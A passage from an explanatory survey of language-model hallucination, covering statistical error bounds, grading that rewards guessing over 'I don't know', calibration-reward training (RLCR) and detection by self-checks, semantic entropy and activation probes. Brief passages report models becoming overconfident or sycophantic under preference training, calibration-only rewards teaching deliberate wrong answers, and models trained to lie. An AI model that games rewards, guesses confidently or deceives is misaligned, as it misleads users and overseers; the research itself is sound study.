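| 100,000 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

Below about 330,000 examples, the lower bound is negative, so it rules out no error rate. The term in N is a safety margin for an unlucky sample and is wide when the sample is small, so a negative bound does not mean that models with less data make fewer errors. At 100 million examples the margin has shrunk to 1.5 percentage points, and the often-quoted rule that the error rate is at least the singleton rate becomes a fair summary for a calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues chose the 20% figure as an illustration rather than measuring it in a real training set.

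The bound also depends on the kind of question. Most country capitals appear many times in any large body of text, so their singleton rate is near zero and the theorem doesn't rule out a model getting them all right, as models nearly do. True-or-false questions have only one wrong answer, so the second term subtracts 2, which makes the bound negative and leaves no minimum error rate. The error rate is an average over questions, weighted by how often they occur in the training data. Users who ask mostly about obscure people are likely to get more errors than this average.

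A larger corpus can also lower the singleton rate, when facts that appeared once appear again. *Innovation* (2026) examines Kalai and Vempala's original bound, separating the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate from the claim about how often it does so. Under the weaker of two sets of assumptions, the bound's error term grows with the corpus, and the bound guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. *Innovation* warns that this might raise hopes of avoiding hallucination by collecting more text, and it derives further lower bounds on the hallucination rate.

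### Errors that more data would not cure

False references to books and articles do not fit the singleton explanation well. Authors publicize their work, so a typical title appears on a personal page, in a CV and in other people's bibliographies, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor models could be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

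A model is poor in their sense if it cannot represent a pattern, or if it can but training has not found a good fit. Their example of the first case is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose it must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". It predicts the next word only from "out of", so it must give "her" the same probability, h, in both cases. Its error rate is then 1 − h on the first sentence and h on the second, which averages to one half for any h, however much text the model is trained on.

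Letter counting has a similar cause. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which it receives as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as eight letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. Kalai and colleagues assume that both systems had similar training data, and conclude that the error came from the model rather than from missing information. The tests were done in 2025, so they show the source of one error but not how well current systems count.

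Kalai and colleagues name three more sources of error. First, some questions are computationally hard, such as a request to decrypt a message without the key. A model cannot reliably produce the right answer however much text it was trained on, although it can still say that it doesn't know. Second, distribution shift can mislead language models, as it can image classifiers. For example, a model may wrongly answer whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier because such questions are rare in its training data. Third, models copy false statements from their data. The researchers offer no theorem for this because they consider the mechanism self-evident, and they note that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

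### How far the assumptions matter

Assuming error-free data makes the argument stronger because it rules out the simplest explanation, that models repeat falsehoods from their training data. Real data does contain falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues expect them to raise the error rate. They also expect a higher error rate when a fact can be worded in several ways, though their theorem for arbitrary facts allows only one wording. Varied wording also makes the singleton rate hard to measure. If two web pages give the same birthday in different words, counting exact sentences gives two singletons, but a learner that recognizes the paraphrase has seen the fact twice.

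The Is-It-Valid test's use of uniformly random errors matters more. If we add to the earlier birthday example 3,276,000 false sentences that the model already gives zero probability, for instance because they misspell the month, the model's output does not change, and it still errs 19.9% of the time. But the set now contains ten times as many errors, so the threshold falls to a tenth of its old value, and the classifier accepts all the sentences about the 200 unseen people. Its mistakes are now 72,800 of the 3.64 million false sentences, which makes err_iiv 0.01 and the bound 2.0%. The theorem remains true, but its bound is only about a tenth as large. Kalai and colleagues allow for this by leaving nonsensical text out of the test, so the strength of the bound depends on how narrowly one defines a plausible error.

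Arbitrary facts are also an extreme case. Birthdays are nearly random and independent, but a dissertation's title depends partly on its author's field, so a model can rule out many wrong titles. Where such patterns exist, the singleton rate no longer guarantees a minimum error rate.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted relationship on data whose singleton rate they could control. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on film facts from IMDb. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 50%.

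That supports the direction of the effect but not a one-to-one rate. At a singleton rate of 20%, the line gives about 10% false statements, half of what the theorem predicts for a calibrated model with plenty of data. This is consistent with the theorem because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. The bigram results also mix two causes of error. A bigram model predicts the year from the genre alone, so it can attach the wrong year even to a film that appears many times in its training data, just as the trigram model confuses "his" and "her".

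Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates were again associated with fewer false statements. They also deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some of the training examples. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the rate of false statements by roughly 40%. This result bears most directly on the theory, because the singleton rate stayed the same while calibration got worse and errors fell, as the bound allows.

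The effect depended heavily on the kind of model. In two versions of GPT-2, which generates text in the same way as today's chatbots, late repetition increased the rate of false statements, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect in any of the four models. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may become prone to mentioning the repeated facts. Their paper lists A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech as reviewers. These initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala, who proposed the theory, so the check was not wholly independent of them. The check supports the theory as an account of how small models learn arbitrary facts, but it does not establish how much of a large model's error rate comes from singletons.

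### Are false statements inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli claim that every computable language model must hallucinate, however its developers train it. They use diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and the possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the "truth" so that the correct answer to s₀ differs from what h₀ outputs, the correct answer to s₁ differs from what h₁ outputs, and so on. Every model is then wrong on at least one input. If the correct answer to each input differs from the outputs of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

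Kalai and colleagues reply that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates. It would look up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and say "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which training pushes towards calibration.

Both sides can be right, because they count abstention differently. In the diagonal argument, any output other than a correct answer is a hallucination. If "I don't know" were acceptable for every input, a model that always printed it would be a counterexample. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) explicitly counts silence or refusal as failure when a model is asked for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate. That standard is reasonable for judging whether a system can do every task, but poor for judging confident error, because "I don't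 know" does not give the user a false belief. The reply therefore succeeds if hallucination is defined as a plausible falsehood.

The theorem also does not establish how often a model errs, because a model can fail on infinitely many inputs that users rarely type. If users type input number i with probability 1/2ⁱ, a model that fails on every input from the 21st onwards errs on only about one query in a million. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) is therefore wrong to infer from infinitely many failures that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the impossibility theorem, with a single set of acceptable answers on which every language model fails infinitely often, and still holds that the errors can become negligible in practice. The singleton bound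 covers only calibrated models and arbitrary facts, but it is more informative about ordinary use because it gives a rate.

### What a system gives up to avoid errors

The database with a calculator avoids false statements by answering very little. Researchers have separately studied whether a learner can avoid them without becoming so narrow. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed the basic model in 2024. In this model, a "language" is a set of valid strings. The learner has a list of candidate languages, sees a stream of examples from one of them without being told which, and must eventually produce only new strings that belong to it.

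Suppose the examples so far are 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the candidate languages are the even numbers and the powers of two. The learner can safely output 32, which belongs to both, but 6 is correct only if the language is the even numbers. A learner that outputs only powers of two never makes an error, but if the language is the even numbers, it leaves out nearly all of them.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every countable list of candidate languages, some algorithm eventually produces only valid strings, even where no algorithm could work out which language is the right one. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, describes how the algorithm at first covers the language broadly but makes errors, then gives up breadth to stay valid as it sees more examples. They call a learner broad if, as the examples accumulate, the probability that it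 can produce every unseen string of the language approaches 1. Kalai and colleagues summarize the results as showing that, for many families of languages, any model that generalizes beyond its data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones, which is known as mode collapse.

This trade-off fits Miao and Kearns's results from repeating some training examples. They attribute the fall in errors to a shift of probability towards facts the model had learned well, which leaves less probability for everything else. We cannot use the theory to calculate how much breadth a chatbot would lose by making fewer errors, because the theory's guarantees concern what happens after an unlimited number of examples. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows a fixed rate of errors instead of requiring perfect validity. It proves that for every combination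 of error rate and breadth, there is a collection of languages for which a learner can achieve that combination but not a stricter one. Researchers do not yet know when a learner can gain breadth by accepting more errors.

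## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

A base model that matches its training text will state some false birthdays, but an assistant doesn't have to. Developers could use post-training to teach it to answer "I don't know" instead. In practice, post-training has tended to make models more confident than their accuracy warrants, and under the usual ways of grading answers, a model never scores higher by declining to answer than by guessing.

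### Confidence before and after post-training

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots that OpenAI published in 2023 and Kalai and colleagues reprint. They show that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. The questions had no option for declining, so the plots cannot show whether GPT-4 also abstained less afterwards.

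Researchers have since found the same loss in open models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compared seven base models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families with their instruct versions, which are post-trained to follow instructions. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, but ECE rose from between 0.02 and 0.07 in the base models to between 0.33 and 0.66 in the instruct versions. After post-training, the largest Gemma model answered 47.8% of the questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.48. If all of that calibration error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 96%.

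*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a smaller effect in six pairs of base and instruct models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1. Putting the questions into a chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's messages from the model's, added another 2.7 points of ECE, so the conversational format may be part of the cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as a user's.

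Developers often post-train in several stages, so comparing base and instruct models cannot show which stage harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* separated two of these stages by comparing versions of Mistral-7B. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, using a loss that is still a proper score. Direct preference optimization trains it to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, and that loss is not a proper score. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also had preference training, which was clearly miscalibrated. The result covers only one family of models, but it suggests that the training objective is a cause.

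Preference ratings could favour assured answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose the raters see "3 July" next to "I don't know" and cannot check the date. If they choose the date more often, the reward model will learn to score a specific date above "I don't know", whether or not the date is right. The same process can make a model adjust its confidence to agree with the user's beliefs, which researchers call sycophancy.

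*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and Leng and colleagues (2024) for the link between reinforcement learning and poor calibration. It also tested a possible fix, in which the base model assigns a confidence to the post-trained model's answers. With five Qwen3 models, this worked worse than checking how often the post-trained model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. Statistical corrections fitted after training are more promising. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), two standard corrections, fitted on part of a content-moderation dataset, improved the calibration of models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

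Base models aren't always well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that they were well calibrated on maths questions when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned step by step first.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on such a test. Suppose a question has n possible answers, at least one of which is right. The probabilities that each answer is right add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability of 1/n or more. Giving that answer has an expected score of at least 1/n, while abstaining scores 0.

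A model with no information about a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it correctly, so a guess earns an average of 0.0027 points. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses scores about 2.7 points on average, while one that says it does not know scores zero. Guessing still has the higher expected score when a model can use a search engine but the search finds nothing useful.

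The proof does not apply to questions where the grader counts withholding an answer as correct. According to *I-CALM* (2026), much of the research on abstention studies such questions, for example ones that are unanswerable or lack necessary details. A model can do well on them by learning to recognise faulty questions, which is a different skill from recognising that it does not know the answer to a sound one.

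To see how common right-or-wrong grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025, taken from two general leaderboards and two tests with leaderboards of their own. Nine of them gave no credit for "I don't know":

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, scored by multiple-choice accuracy;
- BIG-Bench Hard, scored by multiple choice or exact match;
- Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH, scored by whether the answer is equivalent to the correct one;
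- IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions such as a minimum length;
- SWE-bench, which runs tests on a proposed software fix;
- Humanity's Last Exam, scored by multiple choice or equivalence.

The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations should get 5 or 6, so declining may score lower than making something up. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. They also found exceptions outside the main leaderboards, such as BBQ, a bias test in which "I don't know" is the correct answer to many questions.

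Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which was above 70% for most models at the time. Kalai and colleagues do not accept this as a measure of hallucination, because a model that gives only false answers and states 0% confidence in each one has a calibration error of zero.

### Penalties that make declining worthwhile

The obvious alternative is to take points away for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

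p − k(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). A tester who wants answers only above a confidence of t sets k/(1 + k) equal to t, which gives

k = t/(1 − t)

At t = 0 there is no penalty, which is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75 it is 3 points, although Kalai and colleagues print 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.

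Penalties for wrong answers have a long history in school and university exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the confidence threshold in the question itself, and adding such thresholds to the main benchmarks instead of creating more specialised hallucination tests. If the threshold is explicit, one model can be best at every threshold by answering exactly when its probability of being right exceeds it, which they call behavioural calibration. A tester can check this from right and wrong answers alone, without asking the model for a percentage. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which should rise with the threshold.

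In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Kalai and colleagues show how much the scoring rule can matter by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Share of questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |

The older o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but when it gave an answer, it was right only 24% of the time, compared with 46% for the newer model. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini would score −51 on 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. The newer model scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.04 points, so o4-mini is better only if a false answer does almost no harm.

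These figures are OpenAI's own, and the models differ in more than how often they decline, so the table does not isolate the effect of abstention. The newer model also answered too often for a threshold of 50%. It scored −4, while saying "I don't know" to every question would have scored 0. However, it might have answered differently if its prompt had stated the penalty.

### When the grade becomes the training signal

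Leaderboards affect models indirectly, by giving developers an incentive to choose training methods that raise the headline score. Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. But right-or-wrong grading acts directly on the model in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common method for training reasoning models. The model attempts problems with known solutions, and an automatic check gives each final answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is not.

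In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested how this reward affects a model's stated confidence. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which normally require information from two paragraphs to answer. The researchers removed one of the necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, leaving eight paragraphs with each question.

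The model's accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the confidence percentages it stated became useless. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, exactly the values for a system that claims 100% confidence in every answer and is wrong 37% of the time. On six other sets of questions, where 46% of its answers were wrong, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.46 and its AUROC was again 0.50.

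Calibration improved on HotpotQA, where ECE fell from the base model's 0.53 because more of the confident answers were now right. It worsened on the other six datasets, where accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The base model's stated percentages already barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54, even though base models often do well when researchers measure calibration on token probabilities. The trained model's token probabilities, averaged over the answer, were more informative than its stated percentages, with an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA. But they were much too high, probably because the model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning.

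The experiment measured the model's confidence, not how often it declined to answer. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, which found that language models struggle to abstain appropriately and that training for reasoning often makes this worse. By contrast, OpenAI's earlier *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the company's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, left questions unattempted more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did. OpenAI suggests that they may have used the extra reasoning to recognise what they did not know. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, declined only 1% of the questions, so longer reasoning alone does not explain how often a model declines. The difference more likely comes from what the training rewards, though OpenAI has not published an experiment on these models that tests this.

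### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to make the model state a confidence with every answer and to reward it for both. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward. With c for the stated confidence and Z for the outcome (1 or 0), the reward is

R = Z − (c − Z)²

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

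p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term disappears when c equals p, so the model does best by stating its true probability of being right, which earns it p² on average. Because p² grows with p, the most probable answer is still the best one to give. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence, while one with a 30% chance earns 0.09 at 30% confidence. Stating 100% confidence in the first answer reduces its average reward to 0.20.

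The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer given with an honest 60% confidence has an expected reward of −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could teach large models to answer wrongly on purpose. The guarantee also requires a bounded penalty. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier penalty, an honest 50% answer has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 even with the correctness term, which is still less than the 0 for a deliberate error with 0% confidence.

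The table below shows the results on HotpotQA and the six other sets. The classifier in the third row is a second language model that Damani and colleagues trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
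| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the task it was trained for, while accuracy fell by about one point. It also gave the model a useful ranking of its answers by confidence. Correcting a constant 100% confidence after training could not have done this, because every answer would still have the same score. The reward contributed more than the instructions. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model reached 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

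The gains in mathematics were smaller. RLCR reduced ECE to 0.10, from 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward, but the separate classifier was better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. Damani and colleagues matched the classifier by first fine-tuning the model on 500 examples with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, but this version's accuracy on other kinds of questions fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

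RLCR does not teach a model to say "I don't know". A randomly guessed birthday with an honest confidence of 0.3% scores slightly more than 0 on average, so the model still gives a date and leaves the user or another program to discard it. The method is closely related to the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) averages the scores from all possible targets t, with a weight w(t) for each, assuming that the system answers whenever its confidence c is above the target. A right answer then scores ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt, and a wrong one loses ∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt. The paper proves that a model cannot gain by misreporting its confidence under any such average with positive weights.

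If w(t) = 2(1 − t), the two integrals are 1 − (1 − c)² and c², which give the RLCR reward. Training with RLCR is thus equivalent to an exam in which the target varies at random, with three quarters of the weight on targets below 50% and only 1% on targets above 90%. A developer of a medical system would want other weights, because the difference between 90% and 99% matters a great deal in that setting.

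Several papers from 2026 try to improve on this scheme. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies a weakness in the usual training algorithm, which samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The algorithm therefore learns only from confidence values that the model happens to produce. If every response in the group states 95%, the algorithm can't learn that 60% would have received a higher reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning as well as the figure it gives with the answer.

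*CalibraRL* (2026), designed for systems that look up documents before answering, deducts at least one point for every wrong answer, plus a Brier penalty that grows with confidence. A wild guess therefore has an expected reward near or below −1, and abstaining is better if it scores higher than that. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) directly trains the decision to answer or abstain, with a confidence target stated in the prompt. Wu and colleagues had tried this before and reported that their method did not produce different behavior at different targets. *I-CALM* uses no training and instead states the points for right answers, errors and abstentions in the prompt.

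### Objections to the remedies

A penalty for errors could make models decline too often. An explicit target discourages this, because declining an answer whose probability p of being right is above the target t loses (p − t)/(1 − t) points on average. At a target of 75%, declining an answer that is 90% likely to be right loses 0.6 points, as much as giving one that is 60% likely to be right. The harder problem is that a model can only abstain selectively if it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 on its own training task is slightly below that of the simulated system described earlier, which lost about half of its correct answers when its error rate was cut to 5%. RLCR would probably also lose many right answers under a strict threshold.

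Any particular threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm varies with the question, the application and the user. They argue that a stated threshold allows objective grading even if the tester picks it at random. This is convincing for benchmarks, but users rarely give a deployed assistant a threshold, so someone still has to decide how cautious it should be by default. Training a model with one fixed penalty sets the same default for every user.

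How well the training transfers is less certain. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on questions unlike its training data, though that was still the best result of any method compared. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but more than 1 on other datasets. The model could still be highly confident in two contradictory answers.

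These training methods are weakest for long answers. All of this training used short answers that a program could check, and the confidence targets require each response to be classed as right, wrong or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a biography with one or more falsehoods as an error, though they acknowledge that degrees of hallucination would be more natural. If a biography contains 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is only 36%. At a target of 75%, the model should therefore refuse to write it, even though 19 of the claims would be true on average. Most readers would prefer a shorter biography that left out the doubtful claims or marked them as uncertain. To reward that, a grader would have to check each claim separately, and language models used as graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

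## Can a model tell from the inside that it is wrong?

The confidence percentages a model states are often a poor guide to which of its answers are right. Researchers have looked for better signals in the probability the model gives to the word "True" when it checks an answer, in the agreement between its repeated answers to the same question, and in its activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token.

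### Asking the model to check its answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave language models a question and one of the model's own answers, and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability of "True", or P(True), as the model's confidence. This is still a token probability, but because it is for a short label, it isn't split among different wordings of the answer.

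The models came from Anthropic and had up to 52 billion parameters. On trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems, story completion and programming, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, generally better in larger models. It was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and less so without them. Models tended to rate their own answers as too plausible. Their verdicts improved when the prompt also listed many of their other attempts, so that a model judging "3 July" could compare it with "15 June" and "1 January".

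P(True) concerns a claim about the world, and the prompt format doesn't show the model whether it wrote the text or someone else supplied it. Kadavath and colleagues measured what a model can answer by training an additional output to predict P(IK), short for "I know", from the question alone. The target is the share of the model's sampled answers that are right, so 12 right answers in 30 attempts give 0.4. When trained only on trivia, this output still helped separate the maths, code and story questions the model could answer from those it could not, although its probabilities for those questions were poorly calibrated. Predicted P(IK) also rose when the researchers added a relevant document or a useful hint.

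How well self-checking works varies widely. In a later test on two small assistants, P(True) reached an AUROC of 0.66 for one and 0.73 for the other on trivia, and on maths one of the assistants did no better than chance. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog an average AUROC of 0.82 for models that classified their own statements as truthful or not. That test concerned lies, some of which the researchers had trained the models to tell.

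### Comparing repeated answers

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* used it to detect arbitrary errors a year later.

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random choice among the probable tokens switched on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
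3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k.

The entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing. With ten answers, it reaches its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30, if no two agree. The invented samples below show why the grouping matters.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Connecticut? | "Hartford" (4), "It is Hartford" (3), "The capital is Hartford" (3) | 1.09 | 0 |
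| When is this person's birthday? | "3 July" (4), "15 June" (3), "1 January" (3) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Which building can you see from the Moon? | "The Great Wall of China" (10) | 0 | 0 |

Without the grouping, the correct answers about Connecticut look exactly as uncertain as the made-up birthdays. With it, only the birthdays stand out.

The last row shows a case the method misses. Entropy depends only on how the answers are distributed, so it is the same for ten identical wrong answers as for ten identical right ones, and drawing a hundred samples would not help. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), Farquhar says that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and he considers confident, systematic failures the most dangerous kind.

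Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes a variant that needs less computation, semantic entropy probes, which estimate the entropy from the model's activations. Because these probes learn to predict entropy, even a perfect one would miss the same errors.

### Reading the activations

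Other probes aim at truth directly. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, trained a classifier on a model's activations as it read or generated true and false statements. In its simplest, linear form, a probe calculates

P(right) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one token. The weights w and the constant b come from fitting the probe to graded answers, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe does not change the language model.

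How well a probe detects errors depends heavily on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared several token positions in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC for the two instruction-tuned models.

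| Signal | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

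The probe at the exact answer was the best in every column, but its lead over the raw token scores ranged from 0.21 for Mistral on maths to only 0.04 for Llama on trivia. The probe at the end of the question reached 0.72 to 0.77 before the model had written anything, so it must partly detect whether the model is likely to answer the question correctly.

Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the errors by their pattern. A probe could detect questions on which the model gave more than ten different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. Consistent errors, which semantic entropy misses, are therefore also hard to detect from the model's activations.

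In a further test, the probe chose among the 30 answers. This raised accuracy on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. Some of that gain comes from how the questions were grouped. If a model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, choosing its most common answer always fails, so almost any other rule looks good by comparison. The probe added little where the model was already mostly right. Still, the overall improvement indicates that the activations contained information about correctness that did not determine which answer the model usually gave.

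### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A probe can detect a signal that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Researchers test for an effect by altering the signal and observing the output.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this with Google's Gemma 2 models. They first had the models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

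x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ

A direction dⱼ often corresponds to a recognisable property, and aⱼ measures how strongly that property is present. Across all four types of entity, some directions were active almost exclusively on known entities and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. One known-entity direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while its unknown-entity counterpart was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

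The researchers tested each direction's effect by adding a multiple of it to the model's activations. They gave the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it refused to answer without any intervention. When they added the unknown-entity direction, it refused almost all of them. When they altered the weights so that no component could write to that direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals slightly. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the known-entity direction was added.

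The mechanism seems to involve attention heads, which move information between tokens. When a name is familiar, certain heads in later layers attend strongly to it and carry facts about it to the position where the answer begins. Adding the unknown-entity direction weakened that attention even for familiar names. The autoencoder had learned these directions from the base model, which suggests that post-training adapted an existing mechanism to produce refusals. But the added directions were about twice as large as the activations, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

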